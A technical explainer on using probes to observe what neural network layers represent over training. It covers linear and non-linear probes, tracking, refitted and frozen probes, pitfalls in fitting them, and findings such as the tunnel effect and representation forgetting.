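# Probes as instruments for observing how neural networks learn

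## What is a probe, and what does its score measure?

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal numbers. The property might be whether a picture contains a lion, whether a word is a noun, or which player holds a square on a game board. Researchers fit probes to find out what a network's internal state holds at a given depth. When they repeat the fit at many points in the network's training, they get curves of the probe's score over time, which they read as a record of what the network is learning and when. Whether that reading is sound depends on what the score measures.

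A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums (a common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, or the layer's representation of that input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many thousands of steps. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula called the loss reduces its errors to one number, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. The people who run the training save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various steps so that anyone can later rerun the network as it was then. Researchers use probes to study what a particular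 layer represents, because the loss only measures how well the whole network does its job.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the instrument its standard form. To each layer k of an image classifier they attached a second, much simpler classifier:

fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b)

Here hₖ is the list of activations at layer k. The matrix W holds one row of weights for each possible answer, and b holds one offset for each, so W hₖ + b gives every answer a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Fitting the probe means choosing the W and b that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the right answer. Fitting the probe does not change the network's own weights.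 If the network is still training, a stop-gradient operation keeps the probe's error signal from reaching it.

Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, and the reason is short enough to give. Write z₁, …, zₙ for the scores of the n possible answers and zₜ for the score of the true one. The loss on a single example is

log(exp z₁ + … + exp zₙ) − zₜ

The probe's training loss is convex in W and b. This is because the scores are linear in W and b, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting a linear term or averaging over examples preserves convexity. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse one. Two people who fit the same probe to the same activations should therefore reach the same training loss, wherever they start. If the score changes between two training checkpoints, a lucky or unlucky fit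 is thus unlikely to be the reason.

A convex probe can still overfit. The first layers of Inception v3, one of the networks that Alain and Bengio probed, produce a few million activations per image. With that many inputs, a probe can fit its training examples without generalizing, and a single probe can take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer. They acknowledged that this practical compromise treated layers unequally, since 1,000 is a quarter of the activations in some layers and a tiny fraction in others.

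They compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Like a thermometer, a probe must not disturb what it measures. But a thermometer comes with a fixed scale, whereas a probe has parameters that the researcher fits anew at each place. Some of the reading may therefore come from the probe itself. Later work addressed this problem with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

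In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Training directly optimizes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the improvement in earlier layers was a by-product.

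### Why later layers can score better

This result seems to collide with a theorem. Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of Y, written X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the picture, Y the activations at one layer and Z the activations at the next. The network computes Z from Y alone, so Z cannot contain anything about the picture that Y lacked. The same holds if X is the label. On the question of whether there is a lion in the photograph, there is at most one bit to know, and the last layer never holds more of that bit than the pixels did. Yet probes on the last layer answer far better.

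Alain and Bengio resolve the conflict by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump, the raw bytes of an image file written out as digits and letters. The hex dump contains more information, but only the photograph is useful to someone who has a few seconds to recognize the lion and run. A probe score likewise measures how easily a given sort of probe can read a property off the activations. A layer can make a property easier to read while losing information overall.

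A linear probe can score higher on a later layer even though that layer holds less information. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1, and the probe has to tell whether they are equal. No weighted sum of a and b, with any cut-off, gets more than three of the four combinations right. If the next layer keeps only the product ab, it holds less information, because you can't recover a and b from ab. But a linear probe on that layer is right every time, because ab is +1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they differ.

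*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to BERT, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of activations. If different sentences always give different activations, which is a mild assumption, then one can in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so we know how much syntax is "in" BERT before we probe it. The same argument applies to an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations, so a perfect probe would give the same score from the first step of training to the last.

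Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on the task of labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. Since BERT's activations determine which word they came from, they must contain at least as much information about the label as the fastText vector does. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probes measured less information in BERT's activations than in the fastText vectors. The gap was largest in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the label. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data. The probes failed to extract information that BERT's activations must contain, so even a study designed to measure the amount of information partly measured how hard it was to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*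 (2020) includes this difficulty in its definition of information, which depends on what a reader with limited computational power can extract. Under that definition, computation can create information.

If the score measures how easily a property can be read from a layer, there is no general reason for it to peak at the end of a network. The ResNet probes predicted the same labels that the network was learning to output, but probes for other properties can show a different pattern. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect several studies of language models in which linear probes for sentiment or political perspective do best in the middle layers. They write that why linear readability is greatest there is still an open problem.

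### Forerunners

The idea of tracking how easily each layer can be read is older than the word "probe" in machine learning. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) measured how similar each layer's activations were for every pair of inputs, then extracted the main directions along which the inputs varied (kernel principal component analysis). They fitted a linear model to the first d directions and recorded its error, e(d). In a good representation, the error is low even when d is small. On 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs, deeper layers gave lower errors with fewer directions. Their method measures simplicity and accuracy separately. A linear probe fixes the form of the model that reads the activations and measures only accuracy, so it takes less compute and is easier to plot, but gives less detail.

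*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to neuroscience studies from 2003 onwards that trained classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. Neuroscientists also encountered the data processing inequality early, under the name "decoding from the retina". Everything a person recognises by sight has passed through the retina, so a strong enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises objects. Many neuroscientists therefore restricted their decoders to weighted sums, reasoning that these imitate what the next brain region could do with the signal. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates what may be the first such studies in language processing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic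 properties.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A non-linear probe puts at least one hidden layer between the activations and the answer. The best-known comparison of linear and non-linear probes uses Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that receives only lists of moves from the board game Othello and learns to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) fitted probes to its activations h to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and probes of the form softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h)) did much better. On a copy of the network with random weights, the extra layer brought almost no gain, and errors stayed at about 26%. The gain therefore depended on the network's training and not on the hidden layer alone. The natural inference was that the network represents the board non-linearly.

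A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) cast doubt on that inference. It kept the linear probe but changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, as seen by the player to move. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, linear accuracy rose from between 62% and 75% to 99%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-measured the original network and found the same pattern. With the black and white labels, the linear probe scored 0.745 and the non-linear one 0.892, while with mine and yours they scored 0.986 and 0.985. The toy example with a and b explains the gap. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so its colour depends on whether two facts match, and no weighted sum of the two can express that.

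When a linear probe fails, it shows that no weighted sum of these activations predicts this labelling well. The network may still hold the information, and may even store it linearly, because a different way of labelling the same facts could be linear. Some networks do store information non-linearly. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network that encodes the position of a symbol in concentric shells, where no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from an outer one. They also cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe with seven output classes can still tell seven points on a circle apart, but a probe that predicts the day as a single number increasing along a line will fail.

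A non-linear probe's failure is better evidence that the property is missing than a linear probe's failure, but it is not proof. The fit is no longer convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the optimiser may have missed a good solution. The hidden layer may also have been too small, or the examples too few. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of any kind of probing.

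When a non-linear probe succeeds, its score is weak evidence about the network. A large enough probe could recognise lions from raw pixels, and its score would then reflect the probe's own ability rather than anything the network had learned. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in the activations from one that is merely computable from them.

Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of probe to prefer. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe available, because any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. This argument is correct if the goal is to measure the amount of information. But the input largely fixes that amount, and training changes how easily the information can be extracted, so a weaker probe is better suited to observing learning. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that the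 field turn to ease of extraction, and say that they know of hardly any attempt to define it. A linear probe is a crude substitute for such a definition. As Ivanova and colleagues note, most steps from one layer to the next are non-linear, so the network may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot extract. But the linear probe's limits are explicit and the same at every checkpoint, which is most of what one needs to compare scores over the course of training.

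### Three claims from one curve

Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from near chance to 95% during training. Researchers may want to conclude that the property is readable, that the network had learned it by a certain point in training, or that the network uses it. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

The probe directly tests readability, which Lee and colleagues define exactly. For a given network, layer, input distribution and property, the property is linearly represented at that layer if some W and b bring the expected error below a stated tolerance. A probe that does well on new examples supplies such a W and b. The claim applies only to that network, layer, property and kind of input.

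To find out when a network learned something, researchers need to compare checkpoints. Probes suit this well because researchers can fit them to any saved copy of the weights. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives the example of tracking how a model's representations of different languages align during training. But a high score at one checkpoint is not by itself evidence that the network learned anything. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before its first training step, the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer, although the network's weights were still random.

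A layer can also hold information that nothing after it uses. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained a single-layer version of Othello-GPT, which made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the larger versions. But when the experimenters altered the activations and watched the output, the results indicated that the one-layer network was not using that board state to choose its moves.

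## How is a probe attached to a network that is still training?

Every training step changes the network's weights, and therefore the activations a probe reads. A probe that fits the activations at step 10,000 may be inaccurate on those at step 20,000. To deal with this, researchers train the probe alongside the network (a tracking probe), fit a new probe to each saved checkpoint (a refitted probe), or fit one probe once and apply it unchanged to other checkpoints (a frozen probe). These procedures can produce different curves for the same training run.

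### Tracking probes

```
initialise network weights ω and probe weights ξ
for each training step:
    x, y = next batch of inputs and labels
    h    = activations of the chosen layer for x, under ω
    loss = network_loss(x; ω) + probe_loss(y, StopGrad(h); ξ)
    take one gradient step on loss, updating ω and ξ
    at intervals: record the probe's score on held-out examples
```

Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *How to Scale Your EMA*, give the formal definition. Write h(x; ω) for the activations and r(·; ξ) for the probe. The total loss is then

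L(x; ω) − log P(y | r(StopGrad(h(x; ω)); ξ))

The first term is the network's own loss and the second is the probe's cross-entropy. StopGrad passes the activations on unchanged, but its derivative is defined to be zero, so the gradient for ω comes only from the first term. The gradient for ξ comes only from the second, and a single step can therefore update both. Alain and Bengio draw this connection as a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction.

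A stop-gradient blocks only one of the ways a probe can affect the network. Many training programs shrink the gradient whenever its total length exceeds a limit. If the program includes the probe's gradient in that total, a large probe gradient shortens the network's step. A probe that draws its starting weights from the shared random number generator also alters every later random draw, including the order of the training examples. To check for such effects, one can train the network twice from the same seed, with and without the probe, and compare the network's weights.

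Tracking probes are common in self-supervised learning, where the network trains without labels, for example by learning to give two distorted copies of a picture similar activations. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, found that the loss of such a network can keep falling while known properties of the input become harder to read from its activations. A tracking probe uses labels to measure how well a property can be read, and it adds almost no computation because the network has to compute the activations anyway. The software library *stable-pretraining-v1* (2025) offers ready-made linear and other probes that researchers can add to a training run. But the researcher has to choose the property, and have the labels, before training starts.

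The curve also has an error of its own. Alain and Bengio assume that a probe is at every moment as good as the current activations allow, but a tracking probe takes one small step towards a target that then moves. A one-dimensional model gives the size of the lag. Suppose the best probe weight moves by v at every step, and each gradient step closes a fraction a of the gap between the probe's weight and the best one. The gap e then follows

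eₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) eₜ + v

and settles at v/a. If a is 1%, the probe ends up 100 steps' worth of movement behind. Now let the network stop changing, so that v is zero. The gap takes about 300 steps to shrink to a twentieth of its size, and the probe keeps improving all that time although the network is learning nothing. Something milder happens when the network's learning rate drops and the probe's does not. The activations slow down, the probe catches up, and the score rises.

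The lag matters most at the start, when the probe is as untrained as the network. In the digit-recognition network from the previous section, a fully fitted probe reached 2% error while the network's weights were still random. A tracking probe on that network would begin near 90% error, the chance level for ten digits, and fall towards 2% even if the network's weights never changed. A second tracking probe, attached to a copy of the network with fixed random weights, would show how much of the early drop in error comes from the probe's convergence. Raising the probe's learning rate shortens the lag but makes its weights fluctuate more from batch to batch.

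Changes in the scale of the activations also destabilise the probe, because a learning rate that suited small activations can make it overshoot on large ones. Busbridge and colleagues address this with a batch normalisation layer, which subtracts each activation's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. The probe is still linear because W((h − μ)/σ) + b is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset.

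They also recommend attaching the probe to an averaged copy of the network, because averaged weights typically score better. BYOL, the self-supervised method in many of their experiments, already keeps such a copy, called the "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the weights in training. With the setting they use for a vision transformer, each step keeps 99% of the old average and adds 1% of the new weights, so the teacher is about 100 steps behind. The curve is delayed by those steps as well as by the probe's own lag.

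### Do tracking probes agree with probes fitted afterwards?

Several groups have compared the final score of a tracking probe (which they call online) with that of a probe fitted after training (offline). *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the self-supervised method SimCLR, reported similar performance from both. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) gives numbers for networks that differ in the width of one component:

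| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online accuracy (%) | 65.01 | 66.72 | 68.06 | 68.06 | 68.13 |
| Offline accuracy (%) | 65.11 | 66.64 | 67.96 | 68.00 | 68.02 |

In the first set of runs, the online and offline probes' scores differ by at most 0.11 points, while scores differ by about 3 points between networks. In a second set of runs, one gap between the probes reached 0.25 points. The agreement is closer than one might expect, because the online probe had trained on earlier, worse activations and on more heavily distorted images. *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2023) also reports that online and offline linear probes were well correlated on a SimCLR network.

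All three comparisons fit the offline probe to the finished network. Training recipes often lower the learning rate towards zero by the end, as Busbridge and colleagues' BYOL runs do, so by then the activations hardly change and the tracking probe has had time to catch up. The results are therefore good evidence that a tracking probe can rank finished networks, but much weaker evidence about the middle of the curve, where the network changes faster. Testing that properly would require refitting probes at many checkpoints of the same run.

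### Refitted probes

```
choose the examples, layer, probe type and fitting recipe
for each saved checkpoint:
    H = activations of the layer for all examples, under its weights
    ξ = a new probe, fitted to one part of H
    record the score of ξ on the rest of H
```

Offline probing trains a new probe from scratch at each checkpoint, using the same examples and training procedure each time. Each result therefore estimates how readable the property was at that checkpoint, with no lag. *IdEst* (2026), which follows self-supervised training with both online and offline probes, describes offline probing as the standard evaluation in that field. Researchers can also choose the property after training has ended, if the checkpoints were saved.

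In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) refitted probes throughout an unusually long training run. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), long after the networks had fitted nearly every training image. For a ResNet-18, they fitted probes at every epoch up to 300, every third epoch up to 900 and every fifth after that, or about 1,120 checkpoints. Each probe trained for 10 epochs on all 50,000 images, so probing a single layer took about 11,200 epochs, nearly three times as many as training the network, though an epoch takes far less computation for a linear probe than for a ResNet.

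Sharon and Dar used the probes to compare a layer with itself at different times. They took 500 flat slices through the space of possible images, each passing through three training images, and marked 2,500 points on every slice. The similarity of two epochs is the fraction of these 1.25 million points that the two epochs' probes assign to the same class. Separate fits matter here because successive states of a tracking probe would agree partly from each starting where the last one stopped, while the refitted probes share no weights. With the Adam optimizer, the ResNet's first layer became more similar to its random starting state around the time the network fitted all its training data. By the end of training it could differ from that state again.

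Refitting removes the lag but not every error from fitting. Separate fits of a convex probe are guaranteed to reach the same training loss only if they converge, and 10 epochs may not be enough. The size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the probe's weights can move only a limited distance in a fixed number of steps. If the activations grow during training, the same weights produce larger differences between the scores, so later probes may get closer to their optimum than earlier ones. Sharon and Dar acknowledge some randomness in their probe fits. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) handles such randomness by fitting five probes with different random seeds to each network and averaging their scores.

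The main disadvantage of an offline probe is the time it takes to train. SimCLR's recipe trains the probe for 90 epochs, so probing ten checkpoints would take 900 epochs. *On the duality* reports that a single offline evaluation took almost as long as training the network, because loading the images was the bottleneck, and that the probe's learning rate also needed a lot of tuning.

### Frozen probes

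```
H = activations of the layer under one chosen checkpoint
ξ = a probe fitted to H
for each other checkpoint:
    record the score of ξ on held-out activations from that checkpoint
```

A frozen probe keeps its weights and offset, so its score over training shows whether one way of reading the property keeps working. A steady high score means the network still encodes the property in a form the old probe can read. A fall could mean that the property has become harder to read or that the network now encodes it differently. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a language model trained on a coding reward, but the score for refitted probes fell only to 0.792.

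*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses a frozen probe to predict how well a language model in training would do on benchmark questions. The model first answers a set of training questions, which gives a probability of success for each. A probe then learns to predict that probability from the prompt. These two stages account for most of the computation. Measurements at later checkpoints take little computation because the model processes each new prompt once and the probe estimates the result, without the model writing out any answers.

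### Fitting and scoring the probe

Alain and Bengio consider validation loss more meaningful than training loss, though they admit it is not always easy to track. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* splits the labelled training images 80/20, with the same mix of classes in each part. It fits the probe on the larger part, uses the smaller part to choose between settings, and reports accuracy on a separate test set.

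An example held out from the probe's training data can still be in the network's training data. Sharon and Dar fitted their probes on the network's training images and had the probes predict the labels of those same images. That does little harm when comparing decisions at two epochs, but an accuracy curve from such images would rise as the network memorised them, even if the layer became no better at separating new ones. A test of how well readability generalises should use examples that neither the probe nor the network was trained on.

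How much a probe overfits depends on its type. In an experiment by Bordes and colleagues, the linear probes never overfitted. A probe with hidden layers scored much higher, but its score peaked after a few epochs and then fell, so they advise regularisation or early stopping. Early stopping means keeping the version of the probe that had the best validation score. A common form of regularisation adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared probe weights and λ sets the penalty's strength.

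If λ is fixed across checkpoints, the penalty can change the shape of the probe's score curve. If every activation in a layer doubles between two checkpoints and nothing else changes, weights half as large give the same predictions, and the penalty on them is a quarter of what it was. The probe is in effect less regularised at the later checkpoint, so its score can change even though the layer is no more informative. Standardising the activations at every checkpoint avoids this, as does choosing λ afresh on validation data each time.

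The network also has to be in evaluation mode when the probe reads its activations. Many networks use dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training and is switched off for evaluation. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) reports that released code for probing CBraMod, a network pretrained on brain recordings, switched the supposedly frozen network back to training mode at the start of every probe epoch. Dropout then made the activations vary at least 2.3 times as much as they varied between different stretches of recording. For a randomly initialised network, the ratio was only 1.1.

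### Which activations should the probe read?

The probe in the CBraMod code also read the wrong layer. During pretraining, CBraMod ends in an extra layer that reconstructs missing parts of the recording. The official code for later tasks removes this layer and probes the output of the main network, but in the released code the line that removes it was commented out. Many self-supervised image networks have a similar part, the projector, which researchers discard after training. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* states that its probe reads the activations before the projector. A probe after the projector would measure a part of the network that later users don't keep.

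In a transformer, every layer produces a separate list of activations for each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image). The researcher can read one position, average over all of them, or use an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each position and so is not linear. In a language model that reads from left to right, each position can hold information only about the text up to that point, so a probe for a property of the whole sentence has to read the end. The choice also limits what the curve can show, because if the network moves information from one position to another during training, the score of a probe at the second position will rise even though the network as a whole has gained no information.

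Image networks have the same problem in two dimensions, and their layers are often too large to probe whole. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel, the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image, into a single number. This left 256 numbers per image in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones, so the later probes had eight times as many inputs. The extra inputs could explain part of the improvement with depth, but not all of it. From the eighth block to the thirteenth, the error fell from 77% to 51% even though the number of channels stayed at 1,024. The error also did not fall between the seventh and eighth blocks, where the number of channels doubled.

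### Storage and time

The largest layer probed in Inception v3 has 426,320 activations per image. A linear probe for 1,000 classes needs one weight for each pair of activation and class, or about 426 million weights, which take up 1.7 GB at four bytes each. Fitting the probe with Adam roughly quadruples the memory, because the optimizer needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight. Learning a projection down to 1,000 numbers would not help, because the projection matrix would be just as large. Using 1,000 randomly chosen activations instead reduces the probe to a million weights, or 4 MB.

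The effect of this inequality between layers depends on how the network stores the property. If a single activation carried the property, the random subset would include it one time in four in a layer of 4,000 activations, but only about one time in 426 in the largest layer. If thousands of similar activations carried it, the subset would lose little in either layer. A difference between two layers' probe results can therefore reflect how concentrated the information is. Alain and Bengio point out that 13 of their 17 probes read layers with more than 100,000 activations, which makes most of the comparisons roughly even.

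Reading only a subset of a layer's activations distorts comparisons of one layer over time less than comparisons between layers, provided that the probe reads the same subset at every checkpoint, as Alain and Bengio recommend. Choosing a new random subset each time would add noise to the probe's scores. Even with a fixed subset, the score can fall if the network used to spread a property across many activations but now concentrates it in a few outside the subset.

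Reducing the activations also makes it practical to save them. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second when they ran the network, and about 6,000 a second when they read saved activations from disk. At those speeds, one pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes with the network running, and about 3 minutes and 20 seconds from disk. Fitting a probe for 90 epochs would take about 300 hours if the network ran every time, but a little over 8 hours if it ran once and the probe then read from disk. The saved file takes up 4.8 GB at 1,000 activations per image, and would take up about 2 TB at the full 426,320. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint requires a new file each time.

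## What can probes show about a training run that the loss does not?

The loss is a single number for the whole network, so it can keep falling while a large part of the network does nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a network in which this happened. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each and was trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. Because a plain stack of layers that deep normally fails to train, they added a skip connection, which carried the input past the first half of the layers and into the second half. With this connection, the network trained with ordinary gradient descent.

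The second half of the network was expected to become useful first, but it was unclear whether the first half would follow. Probes showed that after 2,000 training steps no useful signal was getting through the first half, although its weights were not zero. The loss curve could not show this, because the second half could lower the loss by using the shortcut alone.

A linear probe can fail even when the information is still present, but that matters less here than usual. A linear probe on the raw pixels gets only about 8% of the digits wrong, so digits that were easy to read from the input became hard to read inside the bypassed layers. That is useful to know when debugging the network, even if those layers still held the information. The experiment does not show whether the first half of the network would have come into use later in training.

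### Do scores rise steadily with depth?

In a healthy network such as ResNet-50, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell almost steadily with depth, as the first section described. The full readings, starting from 99% on the raw pixels, are:

| Blocks | Channels | Probe error after each block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94, 89, 88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
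| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41, 39, 31 |

Only the eighth block made the error worse, by one point. Each ResNet block adds a correction to its input, and researchers have long asked whether the blocks keep refining one representation or whether some replace it with another. A replacement seems most likely at the three places where the network adds channels and shrinks the image grid. At those places the error fell by 1 point, rose by 1 point and fell by 10 points, while each of the other blocks lowered it by 1 to 8 points. That looks like gradual refinement, with the 10-point drop at the fourteenth block as a possible exception. The loss of the finished network doesn't show whether its blocks refine or replace the representation.

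Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3 at four moments during two weeks of training. This network has a second classifier partway up, called an auxiliary head, whose errors also contribute to training. They suspected that the auxiliary head would be ahead of the main one early on. It was, but only slightly, and they do not claim that the lead would last until the end. Separate losses for the two heads could have shown this lead, but the probes at the other layers also showed that the error fell smoothly with depth.

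Later work found that probe accuracy often stops improving long before the output layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs (plain stacks of convolutional layers) and ResNets to classify small photographs. For each network, they looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 19-layer VGG trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this was layer 7. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The boundary can depend heavily on the threshold. In a 34-layer ResNet trained on the same data, it was at layer 20 with a 95% threshold and layer 29 with a 98% threshold.

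By this criterion, the ResNet-50 in the table has no tunnel. Its last probe is right 69% of the time, 95% of that is about 66%, and the probe one block earlier reaches only 61%. The two results are compatible, because ResNet-50 had to separate 1,000 classes, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that tunnels shrink as the number of classes grows. When they trained the 34-layer ResNet on CINIC-10, a larger set of similar photographs, the tunnel began at layer 9 with half the classes and at layer 17 with all ten. The effect was much weaker in the VGG. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel and left the extractor unchanged. Probe accuracy should therefore rise steadily with depth when the task needs all the layers, and a plateau suggests that the network has more layers than the task needs.

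The tunnel still changes the activations. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the independent directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably, and in the fully connected network and the VGG this number fell to about the number of classes. Images of the same class moved closer together and the classes moved further apart. This barely affects the accuracy of a probe for the training labels, because the classes were already separable before the tunnel. But in networks trained on CIFAR-10, probes for ten classes from a different dataset were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and their accuracy fell from there on. The training loss cannot show this decline because it depends only on the labels that the network is learning to output.

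In the VGG, the split between extractor and tunnel appeared early, with the number of directions in the deeper layers collapsing within the first 75 training steps. The tunnel's weights changed much less during training than the extractor's did, but accuracy still dropped significantly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their values before training. Shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, as long as they had at least as many layers as the extractor. So a flat stretch in the probe scores suggests that a network could have been built with fewer layers, but it does not mean that one can remove or reset those layers after training.

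### Saturation

Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, proposed a way to find idle layers that is cheaper than fitting a probe to each one. A layer's saturation is

s = k / w

where w is the layer's width (its number of units or channels) and k is the number of principal directions that together account for a set share of the variance in its activations, such as 99%. The training program can collect the necessary sums as it goes, at roughly the cost of running each layer a second time, and needs no labels. To check that the remaining directions carry little of use, Richter and colleagues removed them from every layer of a 19-layer VGG. With the threshold at 99.95% of the variance, they could discard about two-thirds of the 5,860 directions without a detectable change in accuracy.

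They then looked for "tails", which they define as three or more consecutive layers whose average saturation is at least 50% below that of the rest of the network. Probes confirmed that such layers were idle. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs at their original 32 × 32 pixels, the early layers had high saturation and improved the probe scores, while the later ones had low saturation and did not. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) describes the same pattern in a 16-layer VGG from the eighth layer onwards. *Size Matters* (2021) adds that, over the course of training, these layers come to pass on their input almost unchanged. *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* (2021) points out that the absolute value of saturation does not indicate how much a layer is doing, so saturation is mainly useful for comparing layers of one network.

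In a quick test, Richter and colleagues removed the tail of a 19-layer VGG and retrained the remaining layers. The number of parameters fell from 20.2 million to 2.4 million, and accuracy rose from 86.63% to 89.35%. The test covered only one network and one dataset, but the result agrees with the finding that shorter networks do as well as those with tunnels.

The two groups explain the idle layers differently. Richter and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between image size and network design. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a patch of the image. The patches grow with depth, and once they cover the whole image, later layers have little left to combine. When Richter and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, the size the ResNet was designed for, the processing spread evenly across the layers. At 1,024 × 1,024, it shifted to the later layers.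 There were ten classes throughout, so the number of classes cannot explain these changes. But Masarczyk and colleagues found shorter tunnels with more classes even though their images were all the same size, and fully connected networks, which have no patches, also form tunnels. Image size cannot explain either result. Both factors probably matter, and a flat probe curve does not distinguish between them.

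### Forgetting in the output and in the representation

When a network trains on one task and then on a second, its accuracy on the first usually drops sharply, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The drop can have two causes. The new training may have destroyed the features that distinguished the old classes, or it may have changed their form so that the old output layer no longer classifies them correctly. Accuracy and loss on the old task look equally bad in both cases. As an extreme example of the second, if the new training flipped the sign of every activation in the last hidden layer, the old output layer would give wrong answers, but a refitted one would do as well as before.

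*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) uses refitted probes to separate the two. Its measure is

representation forgetting = A(before) − A(after)

where A is the accuracy of the best linear classifier for the old task, fitted once before and once after the network trains on the new one. On several standard benchmarks, networks that trained without any protection against forgetting often lost little by this measure. Sometimes they did about as well as networks trained with methods designed to prevent forgetting, especially over long sequences of tasks. Much of what such methods preserve may therefore be the match between the features and the output layer, which a cheap refit could restore if examples of the old classes are still available.

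How much the network has forgotten also depends on where one fits the probe. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and measured its accuracy on the first five:

| Stage and method | Accuracy on the first task (%) |
|---|---|
| Before the second task, original output layer | 92.0 |
| After the second task, original output layer | 50.8 |
| After the second task, output layer refitted behind the first task's tunnel | 56.1 |
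| After the second task, new linear layer directly on the extractor | 74.4 |

The third measurement combines the new extractor with the old tunnel. Swapping only the tunnels made almost no difference, so the team concluded that forgetting happens in the extractor, which they note conflicts with earlier work on which layers are responsible. Refitting at the end of the network recovered only about 5 of the 41 lost points, while refitting before the tunnel recovered about 24. Someone who probed only the last layer would have concluded that the network had lost nearly all of its special knowledge of the first task.

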